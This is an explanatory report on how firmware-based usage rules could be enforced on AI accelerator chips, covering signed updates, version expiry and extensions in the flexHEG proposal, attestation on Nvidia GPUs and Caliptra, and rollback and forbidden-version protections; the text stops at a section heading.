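# Enforcing firmware-based rules on AI chips when old versions can be extended or exempted

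## What firmware rules on AI chips are, and why versions expire

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, that data centres use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Several researchers and policy institutes have proposed putting limits on the use of these chips in their firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls what it can do. A firmware version's set of limits, called its ruleset, might cap the computation used to train any one model or require a safety test at intervals during a large training run. AI changes quickly, and so do opinions about which uses of it are dangerous, so the proposals allow firmware updates to change the rules. A chip obeys the rules in the version it runs, so enforcing a new rule requires taking the old version out of use.

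### How a chip accepts firmware

Several components of an AI accelerator run their own firmware. Firmware has an advantage over ordinary software for rule-making because an owner can easily modify or replace software, whereas a chip with a feature called secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Secure boot checks the firmware using two standard cryptographic tools, a hash and a digital signature.

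A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a public formula computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, the formula in Petrie and Aarne's sample code, gives 256 bits whether the file is one line of text or a complete firmware image. Changing a single character of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

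A digital signature ties that hash to a signer. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Producing a signature for a hash requires the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but they can't use that key to forge a signature for another file.

At start-up, a chip with secure boot computes the hash of the firmware it is about to load and uses a trusted public key to check that the attached signature matches that hash. If it matches, the firmware runs. If somebody has altered even one byte, the hash changes, the check fails, and the chip does not start.

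According to Nvidia's product brief for the H100, a widely used data-centre chip, a separate security device already authenticates the firmware before the GPU can boot (quoted in Petrie, 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*). This check can fail if an attacker has physical access to the chip. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware.

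Present-day devices usually have one signer, the manufacturer. Rules shared by several states would need several signers, and Petrie and Aarne give a short program for this. The chip stores a list of authorised signers with their public keys. When an update arrives, the program computes its hash and goes through the attached signatures one at a time. It skips signatures from unlisted signers and repeat signatures from the same signer, counts the remaining valid ones, and accepts the update once the count reaches the required number.

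A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't show whether the signer has since approved something else, and the signature on an old version still passes the check after ten years. Petrie points out that a chip that last updated before a release with a security hole can load it indefinitely, because the manufacturer's signature on the release is genuine. The same is true of a release whose only flaw is that its rules are out of date.

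### Two proposals

The older of the two main proposals dates from early 2024, when *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sketched a security module for data-centre chips. The module would block a chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, an operating licence, which is a signed, limited allowance without which the chip stops computing. Petrie then worked out the simplest version he could, which a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update to chips it had already sold. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip and grants it an allowance, in his example 10^15 clock cycles, or about a week for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip checks the file, counts the cycles down, and halts at zero until its owner supplies another file. Petrie calls the scheme offline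 licensing because the file can arrive by any route, even if the chip has no internet connection. His immediate aim was to support American export controls by making smuggled and stolen chips useless, and he thought a basic version might be ready within a year. This sort of licence controls whether a chip runs but does not limit what it computes.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes such controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported in August 2025 on a company blog post, which said that Nvidia's chips contain no kill switches and argued that a built-in control with a single point of failure would be a gift to hackers. Part of Nvidia's objection is to hidden mechanisms, which doesn't apply to the licensing proposals because they are public, but the worry about a single point of failure does apply. Petrie himself warns that anyone who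 obtained the regulator's private key could issue licences that every chip would accept, and he suggests requiring several regulators to sign each one.

The second proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a tamper-protected design that enforces updatable rules on an AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces it. That paper is the first part of a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder, and Petrie and Aarne's technical volume is the second. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a secure "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read what goes in and out and stop the chip from working. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside. The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules, so whoever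 can authorise that firmware sets them. That might be the chip's owner alone or a group of states. The study mainly considers rival states that would each accept limits on their own AI industry only if they could be sure the others were keeping them too. In 2025 flexHEG was still only a design. Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a first working version at $10 million to $100 million. They estimated that if manufacturers built the hardware into new chips, those chips would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began.

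As of December 2026, there was no public sign that any country forces rule updates onto AI chips. Current US measures mainly concern where chips are. The version of the proposed Chip Security Act in Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had been diverted, and it includes a clause against reading it as a mandate for a kill switch.

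### Why voluntary updates are sometimes enough

Whether anyone needs to force an update depends on what the firmware is for. Suppose a company only wants to show a regulator or a rival that it trained a model within an agreed limit. Its chips produce an attestation, a signed report containing the chip's identity, the firmware it has loaded, and a record of the work. If the company has skipped the latest update, the report shows the older version, and the reader can decide how far to trust a claim made under the older rules. Petrie and Aarne conclude that for this purpose it is enough to publish signed updates and let owners install them when they like.

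If the chip itself has to prevent the forbidden training run, however, its owner can avoid a new rule without hacking anything, by not installing the update. The chip keeps working and enforcing the old rule, and its firmware still carries genuine signatures.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG study, consider an alternative to compulsory updates in which owners attest to the version on all their chips and other states threaten to retaliate against anyone who falls behind. They think this could work in some cases but see two problems. If chips can return to earlier firmware, an owner can install the new version, attest to it, and then secretly go back. If chips cannot return to earlier firmware, whoever updates last has an advantage, because a state that waited until the others had finished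 would be the only one whose chips could still break the new rules. Forced updates limit this second problem but don't entirely remove it, since the old version stops working on a known date whatever its owner intends.

Owners also don't need to be compelled to update when the rules only ever become looser, because they will willingly install an update that gives them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie call this arrangement a ratchet, and note that it appeals to owners who fear what later rules might require. The drawback is that nobody can start with permissive rules and tighten them when evidence of a danger appears, and many supporters of these schemes want updatable rules for that purpose.

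It is hard to compel an update on a chip that someone else owns and keeps in their own building, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and can block an order to stop. As Petrie, Aarne and colleagues observe about remote off-switches generally, the only reliable method is to make the chip stop unless a message arrives. flexHEG does this by giving each firmware version a lifetime, after which the chip locks or falls back to stricter limits. An owner who blocks all messages can keep running the old version only until its lifetime ends. Expiry also helps get bug fixes onto chips whose owners would otherwise neglect to install them. Even a ruleset that nobody wants to change will need patching, because AI methods change and old definitions stop covering what they were meant to cover.

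### The basic flexHEG configuration

Aarne and Petrie describe a starting arrangement that they consider simple and probably workable. It has a small number of approvers, each a state, bloc or body whose digital signature counts towards authorising a firmware update or extension. The manufacturer would load the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. Every approver has to sign a new firmware version before any chip will accept it. Each approver can therefore veto new rules, which protects a state against rules that its rivals might write to its disadvantage. It also means that the rules can be no stricter than the least worried approver will accept.

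Each version has its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock on the device tracks it. Aarne and Petrie suggest shorter lifetimes, perhaps one month, for the first versions, when serious bugs are most likely, and longer ones as the firmware becomes more stable. Lifetimes might have to shorten again if AI began developing so fast that the rules needed constant revision. If a version expires and the owner hasn't installed a newer one, the device locks. In more elaborate designs, it instead falls back to a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of strict limits that still allows some harmless work.

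The scheme would be fragile with only these two provisions. If negotiations over the next version failed, every chip under the agreement would lock on the same day. Any approver could exploit that by withholding its signature until the others met its demands. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse possibility, in which one approver has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign anything, which would shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

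The proposal therefore also lets some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, issue a lifetime extension, which is a signed message that lets an existing version run past its expiry date without changing its rules. If an extension needed every approver, a single one could block it and the hostage problem would return. But because a new rule still needs every approver, requiring only some of them to keep an old version running creates a way around newer rules.

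An exemption lets named chips or owners stay on a superseded version, meaning one that a newer agreed version was meant to replace, or frees them from the duty to update altogether. The version's expiry date stays the same for everyone else. An extension, by contrast, prolongs the version for every chip that runs it, unless the signers restrict the extension. Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration provides for extensions but has no procedure for exemptions, so anyone who wanted exemptions would have to add one.

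### A running example

Suppose an agreement covers 100,000 chips and has three approvers, A, B and C. All three have signed version 7 of the firmware, and every chip runs it. Version 7 expires 90 days after its release. On day 60, all three approvers sign version 8, which is stricter (it might lower the cap on the size of a training run). From then on, version 7 is superseded.

Between day 60 and day 90, versions 7 and 8 both have valid signatures and neither has expired. Some owners will install version 8 at once, but others may wait. A chip whose owner waits until the last day gets 30 more days under version 7's looser rules. If every owner did this, the extra time would total three million chip-days, without anyone forging a signature or breaking a seal. On day 90, any chip still on version 7 locks until its owner installs version 8.

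Suppose two of three signatures are enough to extend a version, and A and B sign a 90-day extension of version 7. If the talks about version 8 had broken down, the extension would have kept 100,000 chips from locking over a diplomatic dispute, as Aarne and Petrie intended. Here the talks succeeded and version 8 exists, but any chip that receives the extension can still run version 7 until day 180.

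## How a chip proves which firmware it is running

On day 100 of the running example, some of the 100,000 chips are running version 7 under A and B's extension, and the rest have moved to version 8. Secure boot accepts both versions, and an inspector can't tell which one a chip is running by looking at it. An owner who prefers the looser rules has a reason to lie about it. With attestation, the chip itself reports its version in a signed report that the owner can withhold but can't edit.

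Commercial chips already do this for a different purpose. Customers who rent GPUs in someone else's data centre want to know that the machine is genuine before they send it confidential data. The customer is the verifier, who checks the attestation, and the cloud company is the party being checked. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs release the keys for an encrypted session only after the attestation succeeds, so a failed check stops the customer's work from starting. In the rule-enforcement proposals, the verifier would be a regulator or a rival state, and the party being checked would be the chip's owner. An owner who trains its own models on its own chips doesn't need the session keys and can skip the check unless something else compels it.

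### The exchange between chip and verifier

The process starts with the root of trust, a small block of hardware and code that nobody can change after manufacture. Before running the first stage of firmware, the root of trust computes and stores that stage's hash, called a measurement. Each stage then does the same for the next. Because each hash is stored before the stage runs, malicious firmware can't keep its own hash out of the record.

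Firmware could still try to overwrite the record of what the chip loaded. To prevent this, the protected storage lets firmware change a value only by extending it. If the storage holds R and a new measurement m arrives, the chip replaces R with H(R ‖ m), the hash of the two joined together. If R starts at zero, loading version 8 produces H(0 ‖ v8). If the chip instead loads version 7 and the firmware then adds version 8's hash to hide this, the result is H(H(0 ‖ v7) ‖ v8), which matches nothing on the verifier's list.

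The verifier then sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip has to include it in the report. Without the nonce, an owner could save one report from a day when the chip ran approved firmware and resubmit it every month.

The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together, using a private key that depends on a secret placed in the chip at manufacture, so the owner can't alter the version in the report. The key also identifies the chip, so if the owner sends the requests meant for a hundred chips to a single compliant one, the verifier gets a hundred reports from the same device. The verifier will notice this if it knows which devices it meant to check.

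So far the verifier has a valid signature from an unknown key, which the owner might have generated on a laptop. The chip therefore also supplies a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The chain links the chip's key to one the verifier already trusts, normally the manufacturer's. The verifier also checks whether the issuer has revoked any certificate in the chain, to catch genuine keys that somebody has since stolen.

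Lastly, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes the manufacturer publishes for each firmware version. If the reported hashes match those for version 7, the chip loaded version 7. If they match no published values, the chip loaded something the manufacturer didn't release, or its configuration has changed.

All this assumes that the private key never leaves the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that undermined attestation on some Intel and AMD server processors. Both companies replied that those products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access. A cloud customer might accept that, since a reputable host has little reason to attack its own machines. A regulator has much more reason to worry if the operator it suspects keeps the chips in its own building, which is one reason for flexHEG's sealed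 enclosure.

### Attestation on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Nvidia offers attestation as part of what it calls confidential computing. Red Hat (2026) said in May that this was available on the Hopper and Blackwell generations, with Rubin to follow. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) analyzes the system's security on the H100, a Hopper chip, and traces the attestation exchange in detail.

Each GPU leaves the factory with its own identity key fused into the hardware and a matching certificate. At start-up, permanent code loads and authenticates the first firmware stage. The GPU then derives a second key pair from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key pair. The identity key signs a certificate for the second key, which signs the attestation reports.

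The certificate chain has five certificates, which cover, from the bottom up, the signing key, the individual device, the facility that provisioned it, the GPU model, and Nvidia's root. The GPU supplies the bottom two, and the driver (the software the host computer uses to control the GPU) supplies the rest. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise present a forged root with a forged chain beneath it. It then checks each certificate's revocation status with an Nvidia service.

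If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the report, which contains 64 records, each with a hash, and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. Nvidia releases the two separately and publishes a reference file for each, so the verifier fetches both files, checks Nvidia's signatures on them, and compares their hashes with those in the report. A current GPU therefore has at least two version numbers where the proposals assume a single firmware version, and a regulator would have to specify both.

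The *Introduction* to Nvidia's reference-value service lists the measured components: the fixed hardware configuration, the firmware and VBIOS, the state of the hardware after initialisation, settings that can change during operation, the microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU, and some signed proprietary data. Measuring every register and all of the memory would be impractical, so Nvidia's engineers picked the settings that matter most for security.

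That list doesn't include the driver itself. A reply in the developer-forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that the GPU signs measurements of the firmware the driver loads onto it, but that Nvidia's attestation doesn't directly check the driver, which runs on the host computer's main processor. To check the driver, the verifier needs a second report from that processor. On the Blackwell system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a remote party checks an Intel processor's report and the GPU's report together. The GPU's own report would cover a rule in its firmware but not one in the driver. AI clusters also contain network and switch chips with their own firmware, and Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar procedure for them. If an agreement's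 rules depended on how chips communicate, the verifier would need reports from those chips as well.

Nvidia produces the reference values when it builds each driver and VBIOS release, signs them, and hosts them on its own servers. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows how anyone can request the list of available files, which are named by product and version. The sample file in Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* has an entry for each measurement and Nvidia's signature at the end, but no description of what the firmware does. A verifier could use such a file to confirm that a chip runs version 8, but would have to learn elsewhere that version 8 contains the stricter cap.

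Some of this works offline. Nvidia runs a remote service that does the whole check, and it also supplies a verifier that customers run themselves. *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the local version compares the values on the customer's machine but still contacts Nvidia for reference files and revocation status. For sites with no outside connection, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of both, though *Customer-Managed Attestation* says customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it. A stored reference file stays correct indefinitely because the hash of a given release never changes, but stored revocation data goes out of date, so a verifier that last refreshed its copy 30 days ago will accept a certificate that Nvidia revoked last week.

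### How outdated and revoked firmware appears in the result

The verifier outputs a list of fields, which Nvidia documents in *GPU Claims*. They include an overall pass or fail, the GPU model and unique identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, and whether the nonce matched. They also show whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled, which may let an engineer inspect or alter the chip's internal state.

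None of the fields marks a version as outdated. The driver version appears as a string such as "550.90.07", and if the hashes match Nvidia's file for that release, the comparison succeeds even if newer releases exist. This makes sense for Nvidia's customers, who may have good reasons to stay on an old driver. A regulator would have to add its own test for outdated versions. Nvidia's *Configuring attestation* describes how the party relying on a report can write a policy that checks the fields. In the running example, the policy could reject every version except 8.

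For the GPU's own certificates and those used to authenticate the two reference files, the result gives the expiry date, a status of valid, expired, revoked or invalid, and the reason for any revocation. It also records whether the revocation service's answer contained a fresh nonce, which prevents an attacker from replaying an answer from before the revocation. Nvidia can therefore withdraw its backing from a reference file by revoking its certificate, and verifiers that consult the service will see the change.

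A certificate revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD" has an intermediate status. The result carries a warning, and the settings in Nvidia's *Evidence Policy* let each verifier choose whether to accept the certificate, so two verifiers could examine the same chip on the same day and disagree. States that relied on each other's checks would want to specify these settings in the agreement.

The chip keeps working in all of these cases. Revoking a certificate changes the verifier's conclusion, but an owner who doesn't care about that conclusion loses nothing.

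A failed check can also have an innocent cause. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and continue to run normally. This repair changes the hardware configuration that the GPU measures. Nvidia warned customers that drivers before version r550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation can fail on a GPU that nobody has tampered with. A regulator that treated every mismatch as cheating would wrongly accuse the owners of these repaired GPUs. It would need a way to investigate first, probably with the manufacturer's help.

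### Caliptra, an open-source root of trust

Caliptra is a root of trust that chip designers can build into their own processors. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware consortium, now hosts its documentation and code. Anyone can read the hardware design and the firmware. NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023) reviewed an early version at Microsoft's request, and the CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists a later audit of the hardware design, permanent code and firmware among Caliptra's benefits.

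The basic procedure resembles Nvidia's, and the published specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, shows how the firmware gets into the signing key. Caliptra calculates a series of secrets at start-up, using a keyed hash F whose output nobody can work backwards from:

- secret 1 = F(manufacturing secret, owner's random value)
- secret 2 = F(secret 1, hash of the first firmware stage and the chip's debug state)
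- secret 3 = F(secret 2, hash of the main firmware)

Each secret yields a key pair, and each key signs a certificate for the next. The first stage keeps secret 2 from the main firmware, so version 7 can sign only with its own key. Otherwise, a chip running version 7 could combine secret 2 with the hash of version 8 to derive version 8's key and sign reports as version 8.

The "owner's random value" in the first line is the larger difference from Nvidia's arrangement. Someone might copy a chip's manufacturing secret at the factory or in transit and later use it to impersonate the chip. Caliptra therefore has two 16-byte slots that a buyer can permanently fill with random data after delivery. Filling them changes secret 1 and every key that follows, so a copy of the manufacturing secret is no longer enough to impersonate the chip. The buyer records the chip's new public key and from then on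 accepts only reports that trace back to it.

The buyer has to be careful during registration, because the chip uses its old key to certify the new one, and a thief might also hold the old key. The buyer also has to handle revocation, which the manufacturer would otherwise do. Caliptra has no general service for revoking the new certificates, so the CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep their own list of accepted certificates or revoke a certificate higher up the chain.

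In a rule-enforcement scheme the buyer is the party under suspicion, so a regulator gains little if the buyer alone registers the new keys. The regulator would want to be present at the registration or have its own copy of the list of keys. Caliptra's openness covers only the root of trust, and the chip company can keep the firmware it measures secret. For most of the chip, Caliptra records whatever measurements the other components send it. The CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat to the design.

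### What a version report leaves out

Even if a verifier knows for certain that a chip is running version 8, the owner might still be able to return it to version 7 later. Rollback protection, a stored minimum version number below which the chip will not start, prevents this only if the minimum has risen to 8. Petrie considers it important to verify, ideally through attestation, that an update has raised this number, and suggests adding the number to the attestation report if it isn't already there. Nvidia's published list of fields doesn't include it. A verifier should also confirm that the chip enforces the minimum, because the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* start-up specification includes a fuse that turns the check off.

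A report of version 7 is ambiguous in a different way. On day 100, a chip might be running version 7 because A and B extended it or because the chip's owner has an exemption. Its clock might also wrongly read day 80, or somebody might have defeated the expiry mechanism. The chip would report the same version number and hashes in all four cases. Nvidia's fields don't distinguish these cases and don't need to, because Nvidia's driver and VBIOS versions don't expire under an international agreement. A chip under such an agreement would have to report its clock reading, the version's current expiry date, and the hash of any extension or exemption it is relying on. The verifier could then find that document and check who signed it.

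The report also shows only what the chip is running at present. An owner could run version 7 for 29 days of the month, then install version 8 an hour before the inspection. The owner can repeat this every month unless the chip blocks a return to version 7, in which case it works only once. Caliptra's start-up code does track the lowest security version that has run, but only since the chip was last fully powered off.

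The extend operation would make a longer history easy to design. At each start, the chip would replace a stored value L with H(L ‖ version ‖ time). The owner would hand over the list of versions and times, and the verifier would recompute the chain and compare the result with the L in the signed report. Deleting or altering an entry would change the final value. L is difficult to store because it has to survive a power cut and the owner must not be able to reset it. Petrie warns that outsiders can usually write to ordinary flash memory, and guesses that a chip's one-time fuses may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, too few for a 256-bit value that changes at every start. The flexHEG design could provide the space, since secure storage is one of the goals Petrie and Aarne set for it.

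If a chip needs licences to operate, the report could also show which ones it has used. Owners might otherwise save up licences and keep their chips running after a regulator stops issuing more. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for this evidence before granting new licences.

The table sets the fields that a regulator would need against the ones in Nvidia's published results.

| Field | What a verifier could learn from it | In Nvidia's results? |
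|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and model | Which chip answered | Yes |
| Verifier's nonce | Whether the report is fresh | Yes |
| Firmware versions, with a match against reference values | What the chip has loaded | Yes |
| Secure boot and debug state | Whether someone could bypass the firmware | Yes |
| Stored minimum version, and whether the chip enforces it | The oldest version the chip could start next | No |
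| Clock reading and expiry date | How long the version may go on running | No |
| Hash of any extension or exemption | Why a chip is still on a superseded version | No |
| Chained record of past versions | What ran between two reports | No |
| Operating licences used | Whether the owner is saving them up | No |

Attestation fields can't help with a chip that never reports. If 99,000 of 100,000 chips send perfect attestations, the verifier learns nothing about the other 1,000, and it will know they exist only if it has a register of chips from another source. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that many rented GPUs currently give the customer no access to the manufacturer's attestation.

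### Dependence on the manufacturer

A verifier that checks an Nvidia GPU relies on Nvidia for the device key, the certificates, the revocation service and the reference values, and often for the check itself. Even Intel, which runs its own verification service, relies on Nvidia's service to check the GPU's part of the evidence. The security firm CENSUS tested H100 GPUs combined with Intel processors on Google's cloud. It found that the main attestation steps worked as expected, but criticised the design for relying on firmware that outsiders can't independently verify and for concentrating trust in the vendors.

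A company renting GPUs can reasonably accept this, since it has already trusted Nvidia by using its chips. Rival states have more to worry about, because a manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to no chip and use it to sign any report. It could build a second version 8 without the new limits and add that build's hashes to the reference file, so that chips running it would pass. It could also revoke the certificates of a foreign customer's working chips. The manufacturer might never want to do any of this, but its home government might order it to. Nvidia also states in the privacy notice for its reference-value service that it collects IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs, which a state might not want a foreign company to have for its most important data centres.

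Alpay and Alpay show that outsiders can determine a GPU's identity, class and approximate location without a key from the vendor. Their software runs as an ordinary job and times the GPU's memory accesses, and they combine these timings with measurements over the network. On a B200, a Blackwell chip made of two joined pieces of silicon, reaching the other piece takes 30 extra clock cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds, and such delays reveal the class of hardware. The results are useful for checking whether a cloud company has supplied the chip it advertised, but they don't show which firmware version the chip is running.

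Another proposal keeps the cryptography but has several parties keep their own tables of device keys. In Petrie's description of attestation, the manufacturer keeps track of each device's public key. Under the proposal, A, B and C would each record the public keys of all 100,000 chips, perhaps by sending observers to the factory or to the data centre on delivery day. Each could then check a report against its own table. The manufacturer could no longer vouch for a chip that doesn't exist, because the false key would be missing from the tables, and it couldn't deny making a real one. On hardware like Nvidia's, the tables would have to hold the permanent identity keys, since the keys that sign the reports change whenever the firmware does.

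The tables wouldn't help if the manufacturer had kept copies of the private keys, because reports signed with a copy would also match the tables. Adding random data after delivery, as in Caliptra, prevents this if observers can be confident that the chip actually used the data. Key tables also don't provide independent reference values. To get those, each party would have to read the firmware's source code, compile it, and confirm that it got the same hash as everyone else. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be open source and open to third-party verification, which would make this possible for the guarantee processor. It isn't possible for a proprietary GPU, so even a state that had recorded every chip's key itself would still rely on the manufacturer to tell it which rules a given hash represents.

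## How a chip is kept from running old firmware

Attestation can show a regulator which chips still run version 7, but they will keep running it unless something in the hardware blocks it. The hardware can't rely on the signature to do this, because version 7's signature never stops being valid. Manufacturers already sell devices that compare firmware with a stored minimum version or a list of forbidden versions. The proposals for AI chips add expiry dates that the chip checks against its own clock, and operating licences that specify a minimum version. For simplicity, suppose that A and B never sign their extension, so version 7 expires everywhere on day 90.

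### Rollback protection

Rollback protection compares a firmware release's security version number with a minimum held on the chip. The manufacturer writes the version number into each release before signing it. The chip usually holds the minimum in fuses, tiny elements that software can switch from 0 to 1 but never back, so the minimum can rise but not fall.

Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* sets out the check for Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and similar machines, not data-centre chips. If s is the firmware's security version number and m is the minimum, then at start-up:

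- if s < m, the firmware is too old and the start-up stops
- if s = m, the firmware loads
- if s > m, the firmware loads, and the start-up software can burn more fuses until m = s

Suppose firmware versions 7 and 8 have security version numbers 7 and 8. A chip whose minimum is 7 can start either one, and its owner can switch between them. Once the minimum is 8, version 7 will never start on that chip again.

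Each increase in the minimum firmware version uses up at least one fuse. Jetson has four groups of 32 fuses, so its minimum can rise up to 128 times. If it rose every month, the fuses would last nearly eleven years. At the same rate, an AI chip with 30 spare fuses, which is within the range Petrie guesses, would run out in two and a half years.

N fuses allow at most N increases in the minimum, however the number is written, because each increase has to burn a fuse that was still intact. In binary, seven fuses can represent any number from 0 to 127, but going from 1 to 2 means changing 01 to 10, which would require resetting a burned fuse. Nvidia does use binary on its DRIVE computers for cars, but it burns the number on the production line and software can't change it afterwards. Nvidia can therefore set a higher minimum only on newly made chips, which wouldn't help a regulator who wants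 to retire version 7 on 100,000 chips already in data centres.

A better way to save fuses is to raise the security version number only when older releases must be blocked. A release that corrects a spelling mistake or loosens a rule can keep the old number. Jetson also has too few fuses to give each firmware component its own minimum version, so Nvidia puts most of the minimums in one signed file and uses the fuses to block older versions of that file. One burned fuse can then raise a dozen minimums, which would suit an AI accelerator with several firmware components.

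Installing an update doesn't by itself raise the minimum. On Jetson, the step that burns the fuses is off by default, and the owner has to burn a separate opt-in fuse to turn it on. According to Intel's documentation for its Gaudi data-centre AI accelerators, the administrator first upgrades the firmware and then sends the device a second file, which revokes the older security versions one by one up to the current one. On the Gaudi 2, the fuses normally have no power. The administrator has to switch it on through the server's management controller, a small separate computer, and then switch it off again to prevent accidental burns. Once the minimum has risen, the device can't go back to firmware below it. Intel's sample status report shows a device with its security features permanently enabled and a minimum of 0, so the minimum-version check would not block any signed release on that device.

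Raising the minimum version is a separate step because updates sometimes fail. Arm's *Programming model*, part of a specification for firmware updates, provides for a backup of the previous firmware so that the device can recover. If the minimum had already risen, the device would reject the backup and might not start. It is safer to install version 8, confirm that it starts, and only then burn the fuse. But an owner who prefers version 7 will stop before burning the fuse, so a rule-enforcement scheme would need version 8 to burn it automatically after a successful start, or the regulator would have to demand proof of the new minimum.

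Petrie notes that Nvidia's product brief for the H100 says the chip has rollback protection, but owners of H100 servers can still return to some older firmware because the protection blocks only releases below the minimum. According to Nvidia's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade*, the administrator turns on a setting called ForceUpdate, installs the older package, and turns the setting off. The *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* still listed this procedure in July 2026. For customers who use Nvidia's Secure AI, the *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that going back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That could mean that the hardware blocks the downgrade, or only that Nvidia won't help if something goes wrong.

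### Flawed releases above the minimum

A minimum version doesn't stop a chip from loading a flawed release above that minimum. Suppose version 6 had a bug that let owners switch off the training cap, and version 7 fixed it. A chip whose minimum is still 5 can load version 6, even if it has never run it. Publishing version 7 doesn't change this, and neither does raising the minimum on other chips. An owner who knew about the bug could keep a few thousand chips with a low minimum in storage and use them whenever it wanted to break the cap. Petrie therefore recommends testing every release thoroughly before deployment. If a flaw still turns up, he wants owners to install a fix that also raises the minimum. He also suggests that the factory raise the minimum on new chips before selling them.

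Nvidia had an accident of this kind in 2021 with its GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers. People mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards, so Nvidia built in a limit that halved the card's mining speed. The limit combined changes to the hardware, the BIOS (the card's start-up firmware) and the driver, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* recounts that Nvidia had promised a secure handshake between the three and said that installing an older driver would not restore the full speed.

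Within weeks, Nvidia released a driver that lifted the mining limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that driver 470.05, a development version for programmers and Windows testers, lacked the complete throttling code. Two German hardware sites found that the RTX 3060 mined at full speed with this driver. Nvidia confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

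A block on older drivers didn't help, because driver 470.05 was newer than the ones that enforced the limit. It was also a genuine Nvidia release, so nobody had to break a signature check to use it. Withdrawing the download didn't delete the copies that people already had. The mining limit was a commercial measure that relied partly on a driver, and a treaty would presumably involve more testing before anyone signed a release. But one mistaken release let owners undo the limit on cards already in their homes just by installing it.

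### Lists of forbidden versions

A list of forbidden firmware versions can block a dangerous version 6 while still allowing a harmless version 5. Nvidia uses such a list on its network adapters, the cards that connect servers in a data centre. These cards are relevant to the flexHEG proposal because Petrie and Aarne consider them the most promising component for outside developers to turn into a guarantee processor.

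On these adapters, the running firmware examines any new firmware before activating it. Nvidia's *Secure Firmware Update* explains that it checks the signature, whether the file is for the same model of device, and whether the new firmware also has the secure-update feature. It then rejects the file if its version is on the list of forbidden versions. Nvidia's sample list has 32 slots, only one of which is filled. The list also has a field for a minimum allowed version, set to 0 in the sample, which could block all earlier versions without using a slot for each. Whoever prepares a firmware release adds the list before signing, so changing the list later would invalidate the signature.

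The list of forbidden versions comes inside the firmware update, so a chip's owner can avoid a new list by not installing the update. If version 8 contains a list that forbids version 7, a chip running version 8 won't install version 7. But a chip still running version 7 has only the list that came with version 7, so it can keep running that version.

Because the list is checked only at installation, an attacker who can write directly to the card's memory chip could also put version 7 there without going through version 8's check. A minimum version number stored in fuses would still stop version 7 at the next start. Nvidia's instructions are also meant for customers who want to sign firmware with their own keys and change the forbidden list if they need to. That makes sense for a company protecting its own network from intruders, but the owner of chips under an arms-control agreement couldn't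 be allowed to hold those keys.

### Operating licences that name a minimum version

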